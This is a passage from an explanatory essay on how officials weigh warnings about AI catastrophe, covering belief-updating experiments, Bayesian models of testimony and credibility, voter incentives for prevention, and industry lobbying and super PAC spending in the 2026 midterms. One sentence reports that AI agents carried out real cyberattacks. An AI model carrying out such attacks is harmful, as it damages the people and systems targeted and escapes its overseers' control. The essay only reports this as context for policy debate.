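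Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which group each town was in phoned the mayors and their tax officials. In the comparison group, 31.7 percent said their town used reminders. Attending the session raised this share by 10.3 percentage points, but the estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about zero to 21 points. Across all invited mayors, most of whom did not attend, the average increase was about 4 points. The mayors seem to have passed the information on, because their tax officials also had more accurate beliefs about the letters than those in the comparison group.

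Reminder letters are a very easy policy to adopt because they are cheap and bring in money, and a mayor can order them without anyone's permission. Hjort and colleagues warn that beliefs may not lead to action as readily when a policy is expensive, technically demanding or politically sensitive. A law requiring AI companies to submit their models for testing would be more difficult in all three ways, and no single official could introduce it. Hjort and colleagues also can't rule out that a recommendation without evidence would have worked just as well.

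### How far one study moves a belief

Hjort and colleagues ran another experiment to see what happens between hearing evidence and acting on it. It involved 764 municipal officials, almost half of them mayors. Each official guessed how much a programme for young children would improve test scores in their own town. Most then saw the result of one of four real studies and guessed again. To learn the results, officials were willing on average to give up 45 of their 100 tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. The researchers value those 45 tickets at about $36.

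On average, the officials' new guesses put about two-thirds of the weight on the old guess and one-third on the study. An official who had expected a gain of 40 points and read about a gain of 10 would end up near 30. But responses varied widely. About 28 percent of officials did not change their guess at all, 15 percent moved away from the study's result, and 13 percent overshot it. Rounding accounts for part of this, because officials could only answer in coarse steps.

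Probability theory provides a standard to compare them with. Variance is a measure of uncertainty. In the simplest model, the weight that a person should put on a study is

weight = variance of the old belief ÷ (variance of the old belief + variance of the study's result).

People should therefore change their beliefs more when they are unsure of their own guess and when the study is more precise. The Brazilian officials gave too little extra weight to precise studies. One study, from Colombia, had a sample of 1,420, and another, from Jamaica, had 130. On this model, the study's weight relative to the old belief should have been about 11 times as high for the Colombian study as for the Jamaican one, but in the officials' answers it was only 1.8 times as high.

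*How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) found a similar weakness among 400 people recruited mostly through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, meaning programme officers and mid-level staff in government agencies and ministries. The rest worked for aid agencies or did research. Participants estimated how much hypothetical cash-transfer and school-meal programmes would raise enrolment, saw invented study results that were randomly better or worse than their estimates, and then estimated again. The results came with wide confidence intervals, narrow ones or none.

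Participants changed their estimates more after good news than after bad news, and they gave too little weight to the confidence intervals. Together, these biases could lead someone to expect an effect almost 10 percent larger than a perfect reasoner would, with a range of likely values 31 percent too narrow. Vivalt and Coville did not find significantly stronger biases in policymakers than in researchers. Before seeing the evidence, policymakers expected larger effects than researchers did and were more certain of them, although they knew less about the programmes. People responded better to a study's precision when they saw its sample size instead of an equivalent confidence interval, so a staffer's memo should probably give the sample size.

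Advocates who fail to persuade an official often suspect motivated reasoning, which means accepting evidence more readily when its conclusion is welcome. Experiments have produced mixed results on how common it is. Hjort and colleagues found that officials, on average, gave no extra weight to results that confirmed their views or made the programme look better. Vivalt and Coville found a mild form of it, a preference for good news. But preschools and school meals are a weak test of motivated reasoning, because few officials have much to lose if the effect is smaller than they hoped. A legislator whose district is counting on a new data centre has a stronger reason to dislike a warning about AI. If the preference for good news extends to dangers, officials will also give too much weight to assurances that AI is safe.

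### Updating on a warning

The Brazilian officials could average a study's estimate with their own. Someone who testifies that AI could kill everyone has no measured effect to report, but officials can still update their beliefs by considering how much more likely the testimony would be if the danger were real than if it were not.

Suppose an official thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the risk of an AI catastrophe is real, and then hears expert testimony that is five times as likely if the risk is real as if it isn't. For example, experts might give such testimony in half of the cases where the risk is real and in a tenth of the cases where it isn't. In 1,000 cases, the risk would be real in 10, and experts would give the testimony in 5 of those and in 99 of the other 990. The risk is real in 5 of these 104 cases, so the testimony raises the probability from 1 percent to about 4.8 percent.

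The official's estimate has risen from 1 percent to about 5 percent, which is the right response to good testimony. But the official still thinks there is a 95 percent chance that no catastrophe will happen, and may well say so in the meeting. An advocate could easily conclude that the testimony had failed. The starting point matters as much as the testimony. Someone who began at 10 percent would go to about 36 percent on the same evidence.

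The factor of five is itself a judgement, and a sceptic will put it lower. Some of the parliamentarians García Martínez met thought that company heads exaggerate the danger to attract investment. If an official thinks experts would give the same testimony in 50 percent of cases where the risk is real and 40 percent of cases where it isn't, hearing it should raise the official's estimate of the risk only from 1 percent to about 1.2 percent. To an advocate, this official looks the same as one who refuses to listen. More testimony of the same kind won't help, because the official needs a reason to think that the witnesses would have kept quiet if AI were safe.

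### Why ten signatories may count as one

Advocates often answer a sceptic with a longer list of names. Suppose each name were separate evidence, from a witness five times as likely to testify if the risk is real as if it is not. A second independent witness would then raise the official's confidence that the risk is real from 4.8 percent to about 20 percent, and a third would raise it to about 56 percent. After ten witnesses, it would exceed 99.99 percent.

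Suppose that all ten signed after reading the same alarming paper and have no other evidence. All ten would sign if the paper was alarming, and none would if it was reassuring, so the official learns only that the paper was alarming, which one name would have shown. If an alarming paper is five times as likely when the risk is real as when it is not, the right answer is still 4.8 percent.

Extra readers help to rule out a misreading. Suppose the paper had a 50 percent chance of being alarming if the risk is real and a 10 percent chance if it isn't, and each reader independently has a 10 percent chance of misreading it. One signature should then raise the official's estimate only to about 2.7 percent, because that reader may have misread the paper. Ten signatures practically rule out a misreading and raise the estimate to 4.8 percent. Even a thousand signatures wouldn't raise it further, because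 the paper itself might be mistaken.

Real signatories fall somewhere between the two cases. Many of the scientists who signed the 2023 extinction statement probably relied on much the same published research and knew each other's arguments. The organisers also wanted experts to see how many others shared the concern, and someone who signs because Hinton did adds less evidence than someone who reached the same view alone. Some warnings do rest on separate evidence. Amodei had Anthropic's six-month study of biological weapons, and Russell's argument that AI systems could pick up goals from human text doesn't depend on that study. But the two concern different dangers, so an official can't combine them as evidence for the same danger. To judge how much evidence a list of signatories provides, an official could ask two of them what each knows that the other doesn't.

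### Insensitivity to scale

Even officials who accept the probability may not respond to the size of the harm. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact*, tested how much more US officials value a programme when it achieves more. The sample was 192 federal employees at 22 agencies in 2021, according to the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact*.

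The officials' valuations had an elasticity of 0.33, so a 10 percent increase in a programme's impact raised its value to them by only about 3.3 percent. If that elasticity held for larger differences, a programme that did ten times as much good would seem only about twice as valuable. Members of the public were less sensitive, with an elasticity of 0.21. Officials who reported more experience with evaluation were no more sensitive to impact than the others, according to the World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?*, which discusses the same experiment.

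Toma and Bell found that part of the problem was the difficulty of weighing several complicated figures at once. They tested two aids, one that showed programmes side by side and one that combined the features of a programme's impact into a single figure. The aids raised the officials' elasticity by 0.20, to about 0.53, so a programme with ten times the impact would seem roughly three and a half times as valuable. That is a large gain from a change in presentation, but the officials were still far from valuing programmes in proportion to their impact.

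Nobody has shown that the same ratio holds for deaths on the scale that people who warn about AI describe. As an illustration, a catastrophe that killed all eight billion people would be 160 times as deadly as a pandemic that killed fifty million, but at an elasticity of 0.33, preventing it would seem only about five times as valuable. Many people would object that extinction is different in kind because nobody would be left to recover, and some officials may feel this strongly. With other officials, an advocate may gain very little by winning a long argument about whether AI would kill fifty million people or everyone.

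Advocates can easily make a side-by-side comparison for AI, for example by comparing the cost of a testing laboratory ($15 million) with what the government spends on screening for natural pandemics. A single figure for expected deaths is harder to produce because it requires choosing a probability, and an official may reject the whole calculation over that number.

### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

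Surveys can show how far a group's views have moved, but not what changed anyone's mind. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of elected officials from American counties, municipalities and townships, with 524 respondents in spring 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys.

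| Share of local officials who thought that | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| Government should regulate AI (Republicans) | 43% | 68% |
| Government should regulate AI (Democrats) | 75% | 84% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |

These are big changes for a single year. In 2022 optimists and pessimists were about equal in number, and a year later there were more than twice as many pessimists. Republican support for regulation rose by 25 points, which halved the gap between the parties.

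The cause is less clear. Hatz and colleagues point to ChatGPT but say they cannot rule out other influences. The pause letter appeared before the second survey, and the extinction statement came out during it. Some officials may have reacted to the warnings and others to using a chatbot. A pessimistic answer about the year 2100 also doesn't mean that an official expects a catastrophe. Across both surveys, 83 percent expected more surveillance by 2050, 69 percent expected more misinformation, and nearly half expected fewer jobs in their community. These worries are enough to explain a negative view of AI, even if officials never considered extinction.

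Democrats and Republicans expected broadly similar effects from AI, but Democrats remained more supportive of regulation in general and of most specific policies. Across both surveys, 80 percent of respondents supported stricter data privacy rules and 72 percent supported rules to make AI systems safe, robust and fair. Only 24 percent thought a universal basic income would be beneficial. An official can therefore be convinced that AI will destroy jobs and still reject the best-known proposal for dealing with the job losses.

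Some 52 percent of the officials did not feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI, while 30 percent did, and 57 percent thought it unlikely that they would have to make any in the next few years. Most therefore expected somebody else to write the rules, which made it easier for them to support regulation.

State legislators have more power over AI companies than township officials do. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, was published in January 2026 but reports a survey of state legislators from December 2021 to early 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The researchers emailed 7,355 legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states took part. With a response rate of about 2 percent, the sample probably over-represents people interested in AI, although it resembled state legislators as a whole except for having slightly more Republicans. Respondents in both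 parties broadly supported AI policy, including some kinds of regulation that might have seemed controversial.

Jacobson and colleagues combined the survey with case studies of AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They conclude that cooperation was easier while neither party clearly owned the issue and legislators deferred to nonpartisan experts, and that it became harder as lobbyists organised and proposals became tougher. This may still be consistent with the shrinking gap between the parties that Hatz and colleagues found, because they asked about regulation in general, and it is easier to agree that government should regulate AI than to agree on a bill that says which companies must do what. Both surveys ended well before the insiders' warnings of 2026.

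### A danger with no track record

The experiments are reasonable evidence that many officials will listen to a stranger with relevant facts, change their minds somewhat and occasionally act. This is probably true for AI as well, though the effects may differ in size. Some differences between AI and the issues studied make persuasion harder, and at least one makes it easier.

The main difficulty is that researchers cannot test human extinction in a trial. By contrast, reminder letters had already raised tax payments in several countries before Brazilian mayors were told about them. Nakajima (2021) found that American education officials prefer larger studies and studies from places like their own. Warnings of an AI catastrophe do badly by both standards, because no such catastrophe has happened anywhere. The same officials had no preference for experiments over observational studies, which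 suggests that they do not insist on the most rigorous methods. They might accept laboratory tests of AI systems, or comparisons with other technologies, as some evidence. But they were choosing among studies of schools, and an argument about systems that nobody has built is much further from what they know.

The messengers were also unusually well placed. Zelizer represented a bipartisan caucus inside the legislature and did not ask for anyone's vote, and the Brazilian session took place at a convention run by the mayors' own association. An advocate whose organisation openly seeks to prohibit superintelligence is not neutral, and officials will take that into account. The veterans' bills also met little opposition, with only one of the 16 drawing any votes against it, whereas a legislator who hears a warning about AI may hear from an industry lobbyist the same day. Five extra cosponsorships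 per hundred is therefore probably too much to expect for a contested AI bill, at least among legislators with no prior sympathy for it.

Officials' views on AI should be easier to change in one respect. People who are unsure of their own view ought to give more weight to new information, and half of the local officials said they did not know enough to decide anything about AI. The policymakers whom Vivalt and Coville tested were confident about programmes they hardly knew, so new evidence was less likely to change their minds. A first briefing on AI may therefore change an official's view more than a first briefing on preschools would. The same openness helps whoever briefs the official first, including a lobbyist with the opposite message. A belief that changed after one half-hour meeting can also change back after another.

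Advocates can give officials something like a track record by making checkable claims. Amodei's forecast to senators about AI and biological weapons covered a period that ended in July 2026. An official can now ask which hard steps current systems fill in for someone making such a weapon, and whether anyone outside the AI companies has tested this. The answers would help the official decide how much weight to give Amodei's next forecast, though they won't settle whether people could keep control of a superintelligence.

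## Why a convinced official may still not act

An official who believes Amodei about biological weapons still has to put that danger ahead of other priorities. Preparing for a disaster takes money, staff and political favours this year, while the benefit comes later, if at all. Other people may control the committee or votes a proposal needs, and some companies spend heavily to stop such proposals.

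### What voters reward

The best-known evidence on how voters treat prevention comes from floods, storms and fires. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal disaster spending in American counties with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They sorted federal programmes into relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood control and planning for earthquakes. They took the damage from each disaster from a separate database.

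Leaving out some technical detail, their model was

vote share of the president's party = county effect + year effect + a × damage + b × relief + c × preparedness + d × the party's share last time + error.

The county effect accounts for whatever stays the same about a county, and the year effect accounts for national swings. The remaining variation shows whether the president's party did better than usual in a county after more money went there. It did after relief spending, but Healy and Malhotra found no effect on average for preparedness spending. When they left out one election at a time, their estimate of c ranged from slightly negative to almost exactly zero and was never statistically significant.

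Voters still had a lot to gain from preparedness. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar avoided more than $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in total. Spending 1 percent more on preparedness over two election cycles reduced damage in the next one by only 0.11 to 0.13 percent, but damage averaged $16.5 billion a year and preparedness spending $195 million, so the avoided damage was worth far more than the added spending. The $15 figure is less certain than the finding that preparedness saves more than it costs. Counties often get preparedness money after a bad disaster, when damage would have fallen anyway. Healy and Malhotra adjusted for earlier damage but could not assign the money at random.

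The federal government spent about 16 times as much on relief as on preparedness over those years, and the gap grew. Officials at its disaster agency told Healy and Malhotra that after the Loma Prieta earthquake and Hurricane Andrew, critics had focused on failures to help the victims.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) argue in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* that voters do care about prevention. In national surveys in 2021 and 2023, a large majority wanted more spending on it, even if that meant higher taxes or cuts elsewhere. Respondents preferred prevention to relief and rewarded hypothetical candidates more for it. This support extended to actual votes, where ballot measures on disaster prevention were as likely to pass as other measures.

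Both findings can be true, because Healy and Malhotra measured votes for a president, and few people know what the president has spent on levees in their county, while someone voting on a ballot measure has the proposal in front of them. Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters don't reward preparedness because they lack information, and that officials make the problem worse by misjudging the public. They cite a 2022 study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than preparedness. In a brief on that study, *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, the 2035 Initiative, a climate policy group, advises legislators that they could improve their chances of re-election by using public support for preparedness.

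If Gilens and colleagues are right, an advocate can offer an official useful publicity. A legislator who funds a testing laboratory might gain votes if local newspapers report what the laboratory does. Without publicity, the official is in much the same position that Healy and Malhotra describe, even if voters favor prevention.

### Six percent or fifty-one

Suppose a disaster has a 3 percent chance of happening each year, and an official serves for two years. The chance of a disaster during that term is 1 − 0.97², or about 6 percent. Over 20 years it is about 46 percent, so the country would be foolish to ignore the danger. But each of the ten officials who hold the post in that time has about a 94 percent chance of serving without a disaster.

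At 30 percent a year, the chance of a disaster within two years is 1 − 0.7², or 51 percent. Suppose that preparing loses the official some support today but gains more if the disaster strikes during the term. For preparing to be worthwhile to someone who cares only about re-election, the gain must be about 17 times the loss if the chance of disaster is 6 percent, but only about twice the loss if it is 51 percent.

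Persuading an official that dangerous AI is three years away rather than twenty therefore changes the official's incentives, even if the danger itself is no bigger. Length of service matters too, because the 3 percent yearly risk adds up to about 17 percent over a US senator's six-year term.

Shorter timelines don't always give an official a stronger electoral incentive to act. An official with two years left in office gets no reward for starting an agency that takes six years to set up, whatever the yearly risk. Electoral incentives also cover only disasters that people survive, because extinction would leave no voters to reward or punish anyone. An official might still act out of conscience or for the sake of their children.

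The reward also depends on the disaster happening and preparation softening it. When prevention works completely, officials have nothing to show for it. If a testing law stops a company from releasing a model that would have helped someone make a pathogen, nobody sees the epidemic that didn't happen. But voters can easily see the company's late launch and the cost of the tests, and a rival candidate can ask what the money bought. Healy and Malhotra list this among the likely reasons for voters' indifference, since nobody can observe what a storm would have done without the flood defences. A testing agency could partly solve this problem by publishing the dangerous faults it finds in unreleased models.

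### Worried voters with other priorities

By the midterm elections of November 2026, AI was unpopular in the United States. Two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said it would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. How much the issue matters to voters is harder to measure, because their answers depend heavily on what pollsters ask.

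In July, fewer than 1 percent of Americans told Gallup (2026) that the advancement of computers or technology was the country's most important problem. Some people who fear that AI will take their jobs may have said "unemployment" instead. In October, voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). After the election, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan said that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1 percent (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

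The NBC exit poll gives a much higher figure than Buchanan's 1 percent. Data centres were "crucial" to 23 percent of voters' choices for Congress and a "major" factor for another 33 percent, as Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. Both figures can be right, because a voter can rate any number of issues as major. Someone who was angry about petrol prices, corruption and a data centre down the road, but who voted mainly because of petrol prices, would be counted in NBC's 56 percent but not in Buchanan's 1 percent. A legislator deciding what to work on needs both figures, because very few voters will choose a candidate on AI alone, but more than half may hold a bad record on AI against a candidate.

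Voters may judge an official's record on AI by their concerns about local data centres. Mills reports that voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot contests, and that people complained about electricity bills, water and the environment. In Buchanan's focus groups, some called the buildings "soulless". A governor can satisfy these voters by refusing a permit, without mentioning frontier AI.

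Some legislators think AI matters more to voters than the polls suggest. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, said AI is consistently among the top issues when he talks to voters at home (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). People who seek out Foster may be unusually interested in AI because he works on it. But members of Congress often use such conversations to judge how much voters care about an issue, so he may act on them whatever Gallup's polls show.

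A weak economy can make AI regulation a lower priority. The political scientist Chinnu Parinandi studied 181 state AI bills from 2018 to 2022 and describes the results in the Niskanen Center podcast *Making AI policy* (2025). States were less likely to adopt AI policies when unemployment or inflation rose. He thinks lawmakers feared being blamed for anything that seemed to eliminate jobs.

### Whose committee, and which remedy

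A legislator who wants to act also needs the right committee. Each committee in Congress is responsible for certain subjects, and AI is relevant to many of them, including trade, defence and consumer protection.

Foster and Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, want the House to set up a select committee on AI with the power to summon witnesses. Democrats will have the majority to do it in January. LaCasse points out that they may struggle to win over colleagues on the committees that already oversee AI. Those colleagues would have to share hearings, publicity and influence, so they may agree with Foster about the danger and still oppose the new committee. A select committee usually can't send bills to the floor, so the older committees would probably still decide what happens to AI legislation.

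Agreeing that AI is dangerous also doesn't settle what to do about it. Sanders wants to ban superintelligence, and Lieu wants a "kill switch" in any federal law. At the event that Mills covered, Nick Penniman, who runs the political reform group Issue One, called for product liability and a federal agency to evaluate AI systems before release. The law professor Nathaniel Persily thought that existing liability law could handle some specific harms but not an existential risk. Andrew Mamo, an adviser to Democratic candidates, didn't want a national ban on building data centres. When asked what policymakers should do for workers who fear AI, he admitted that "a robust policy response" did not yet exist.

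Disagreement over the remedy can defeat a majority that accepts the warning. Suppose 66 of the 100 US senators accept it, but 26 of them will vote only for a testing agency, 22 only for liability and 18 only for a ban. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so none of the three passes. Another expert witness might persuade four more senators without changing the result. The senators would do better to find a measure that all three groups would accept, even if none of them prefers it.

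### The fear of losing to China

Orpheus found in 2023 that congressional staffers worried about losing to China if they regulated AI. Someone with this worry could fully believe a warning about AI and still oppose the measure it supports. Suppose a senator thinks there is a 5 percent chance of catastrophe if American and Chinese companies race each other. If only the Americans pause, she thinks the chance falls only to 4 percent, because the Chinese carry on, while the chance of a decisive Chinese military lead rises from 10 to 40 percent. She votes against the pause. She would vote for a pause by both countries, because she thinks it would cut the chance of catastrophe to 1 percent and leave the military balance unchanged. More evidence for the 5 percent estimate may not move her much, because she needs a way to check that China has stopped.

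The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the objection's strength depends on what the official is asked to do. It is strong against a long pause by one country but weak against a test that delays a release by three weeks. It is also weaker against an international agreement. In September 2026, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote that the company wanted global standards "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities", according to LaCasse.

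The argument about China did little for the politicians who used it in the midterms. The Republican lobbyist Greta Joynes said that "beat China" did not resonate in the places where it needed to (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*). She was talking about voters, and officials responsible for national security may find the argument more persuasive because they would be blamed if the United States lost its lead.

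### How Congress cooled in 2024

Companies that oppose strict rules can use all of these obstacles. In 2024 Politico described a loosely coordinated lobbying campaign led by IBM and Meta. Nvidia, smaller AI firms, Andreessen Horowitz and the billionaire Charles Koch also took part. They argued that AI was far more a business opportunity than an existential danger, and that strict safety rules would let China take the lead from America.

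Lieu changed his mind most clearly in that period. He had signed a statement on extinction risk, and in 2023 he said he was "freaked out" by the most advanced systems. A year later, as co-chair of the House task force on AI, he told Politico that being scared of frontier models was not enough to legislate on, and that he would need to know what harm a law was meant to stop. The task force's chair, the Republican Jay Obernolte, said that licences for frontier AI were "the wrong path" and that his colleagues had become "much more realistic" about the danger.

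Obernolte had by then spent months talking to IBM and its allies, but the timing alone can't show that lobbying changed anyone's views. Views could also have changed because a year had passed without a catastrophe and the shock of ChatGPT had worn off. Lieu's question was also a good one, and people who wanted licences should have had a specific answer to it. By September 2026, after AI agents had carried out real cyberattacks and an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a warning of extinction, Lieu was again calling for strong measures. He may have been waiting for a concrete harm.

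### Access to British ministers

Technology companies regularly meet British ministers and senior civil servants. Ministers held 90 meetings with executives from Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft between July and December 2024, according to Democracy for Sale's *Revealed*. City AM's *Peter Kyle hits back at claims Labour is too close* reports 161 recorded meetings between the technology industry and ministers or senior civil servants in the same six months. ControlAI took about 16 months to hold a similar number, mostly with backbenchers, who cannot draft a government bill.

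The two counts cover different kinds of meetings. Amazon and Microsoft sell computing services to the government, and many of the 161 meetings may have had nothing to do with AI safety. A list of meetings also doesn't show what anyone said or whether it worked. But a minister who meets an industry six times a week will hear its objections often, and probably before a bill exists. The industry's opponents may have to wait until there is a bill to respond to.

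Ministers reject the idea that they have been captured. Baroness Jones told the House of Lords that the claim that government listens only to big technology companies was "as unfair as it is unfounded". Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, defended the meetings as the way to "deliver value for the public". He has a point, since the few companies that make frontier AI know things about their systems that nobody else does, and a government that wants to regulate the technology has to talk to them.

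### Money in the 2026 midterms

American companies and investors can also spend money on elections, including through super PACs, which are committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums for or against candidates as long as they do not coordinate with the candidates' campaigns. Two networks of super PACs opposed each other over AI in 2026. NDTV Profit reports their spending and results, and Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* covers their donors.

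| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main backers | Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz | Anthropic, which gave about half of the $80 million raised by September |
| Aim | Light federal rules | Stricter oversight |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48, with two races still undecided | 10 of 17 |

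Leading the Future's success rate looks much better, but the group mostly backed candidates in safe seats. A donor who backs the likely winner of every race will have an excellent record without changing any result. HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) summarises an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries. Only 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election.

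The best-known primary was in New York in June, when Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law, ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, Public First spent $15 million in his favour, and he lost. The side that spent less won, and one race can't show how much either sum mattered, but his defeat looked like a warning to any legislator thinking of regulating AI. Bores himself blamed AI "oligarchs". The victory also cost Leading the Future donations. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million, and that Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he would give no more.

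In November the group's riskier bets failed. Its affiliates and a closely linked committee spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million, depending on the report, backing the Republican senator Darline Graham in South Carolina, but she lost in a state that Donald Trump had won by 18 points. Public First helped to elect Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had both written major state AI laws. Rutinel had made his AI record central to his campaign, which is some evidence that a politician can take credit for preventing harm.

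The national swing probably accounts for many of these results on both sides. Democrats did very well across the country, and Graham was a Republican. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* notes that several Republicans whom Public First supported lost too.

Donors also want more than election wins. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, says that Leading the Future set out to scare lawmakers away from AI safety altogether (Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*). If she is right, the effect would be that lawmakers don't introduce some bills, which election results wouldn't show. But Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear voters more than the industry's money from now on. Money also doesn't guarantee obedience. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements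 for Byron Donalds in the race for governor of Florida, but he came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders opposed.

Opponents of a law have one lasting advantage: they only have to win once. A federal bill must pass the House and the Senate and escape a veto. If opponents have a 40 percent chance of stopping it at each of those three stages, it has only about a 22 percent chance of becoming law.

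### The case for waiting

The people who fund Leading the Future say they want AI regulated by a single set of national rules. Zac Moffatt, one of its strategists, praised candidates who see "the need for a national regulatory framework on AI" (Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*). They object to differing state laws, which can multiply a developer's costs. If ten states each required a different $300,000 audit, a developer would have to pay $3 million. OpenAI could easily absorb that, but a young company with $5 million in the bank might close, leaving the largest firms with fewer competitors. A law can avoid much of this by exempting small companies.

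Penniman doubts that the industry is sincere in asking for regulation. He sums up its position as a request for rules that "don't really do too much". A weak federal law that overrode stronger state laws would suit the companies, so the dispute is partly about how strict the national framework would be.

The most serious objection is that lawmakers don't yet know enough. Parinandi says that regulators work better when they can foresee a rule's effects and know what the public wants, and that lawmakers dealing with AI have very incomplete information about both. He gives the example of early electricity regulation in some American cities, where elected politicians kept power companies' prices low to please voters. The companies could not afford to improve their infrastructure, and service suffered. A premature AI rule could do similar damage by fixing in law a test that soon stops measuring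 anything useful, or by delaying a medical use that would have saved lives.

Both sides can cite what happened next with electricity. The companies themselves asked state governments to step in, and the states set up specialised commissions to regulate them. The early rules were bad, but the solution was a better regulator. The states also had time to correct the cities' mistake, because underinvestment in power lines does harm slowly.

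Waiting for more information makes sense if it will arrive before the harm. Someone who expects dangerous AI in twenty years can reasonably let the states experiment and then copy whatever works, while someone who expects it in three and thinks the damage could be permanent will accept a clumsy rule now. The two might still agree on a law that expires after three years unless Congress renews it. Companies would be stuck with a bad rule for three years, and Congress would have to look at the evidence again before extending it.

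## Deadlines, probabilities and the cost of a false alarm

Officials are more willing to accept a clumsy law if they think dangerous AI is close, so people who want action have a reason to name a near date for its arrival. But if that date passes and dangerous AI has not arrived, officials may be less willing to listen the next time those people, or anyone else, warn about AI.

Predicting a near date can also damage credibility immediately. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just quit Anthropic after four months, wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action. But one senior House Democrat told Solender of Axios that Coxon was wrong and that anyone who brings "extreme predictions like that usually undermines their credibility". The lawmaker agreed that Congress needed to understand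 AI better, and wanted a select committee to study it so that their own staff wouldn't have to. Because Coxon wrote "could", he won't strictly have been wrong if everyone is still alive in 2030, but most people will probably remember the date and forget that he was describing a possibility.

### What a failed warning costs

Suppose an official hears a warning from a stranger. She thinks there is a 50 percent chance that he is well calibrated, meaning that events he calls 60 percent likely happen 60 percent of the time. Otherwise he is an alarmist, and the events he warns of happen 5 percent of the time, whatever number he gives.

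He tells her there is a 60 percent chance of a serious AI disaster within two years, and two years pass without one. With a calibrated warner, that would happen 40 percent of the time, and with an alarmist 95 percent of the time. Her trust, meaning the probability she gives to his being calibrated, should fall to

0.5 × 0.40 ÷ (0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 30 percent.

If he had said 10 percent, the two quiet years would lower her trust only to about 49 percent. The table gives the results for other probabilities he might have stated, with her trust starting at 50 percent each time.

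| Chance he stated | Her trust if nothing happens | Her trust if the disaster happens |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49% | 67% |
| 25% | 44% | 83% |
| 60% | 30% | 92% |
| 90% | 10% | 95% |

A calibrated warner should expect to gain trust by making the bold forecast. Averaged over both outcomes, the official's trust in him would be about 67 percent after a "60 percent" warning, compared with about 33 percent for an alarmist who gave the same warning. After a "10 percent" warning, trust in either would be near 50 percent, because the official learns almost nothing from the outcome about whether the warner is calibrated.

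Giving the cautious number can also do harm. Suppose the official can spend $1 billion on preparations that would prevent $10 billion of damage, so preparing is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above 10 percent. If she hears "60 percent", she should estimate the chance at 32.5 percent, halfway between 60 and 5, and prepare. If she hears "10 percent", she should estimate it at 7.5 percent and do nothing. If the true chance is 60 percent, a warner who says 10 percent to protect his reputation saves her $1 billion but exposes the country to an expected loss of $6 billion.

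The trust he protects may not be worth that much. With her trust down to 30 percent, a second "60 percent" warning would still bring her estimate to about 21 percent, which is enough for her to prepare again. On these numbers, she would not ignore him until the fourth warning, after three had failed. If preparing cost $2.5 billion instead, she would need an estimate above 25 percent, so she would ignore the second warning. An advocate who asks for something expensive therefore has less room for error than one who asks for a small testing programme.

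The model leaves out a lot. Real officials may hear "60 percent" as "it will happen", and may hold one person's failed forecast against the whole field. The official in the model also learns nothing about the warner from the number itself. If calibrated warners say "60 percent" in one warning out of ten and alarmists say it in five out of ten, just hearing it should cut her trust in the warner from 50 to 17 percent. The lawmaker who dismissed Coxon may have been reasoning this way.

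A warning can also prevent the event. Governments and companies spent heavily on fixing the year 2000 computer bug, little went wrong, and people still disagree about how real the danger was. Finally, the damage in the model is a financial loss that a country can recover from. If the loss is permanent, there is no later warning to save credibility for.

### Tornadoes and volcanoes

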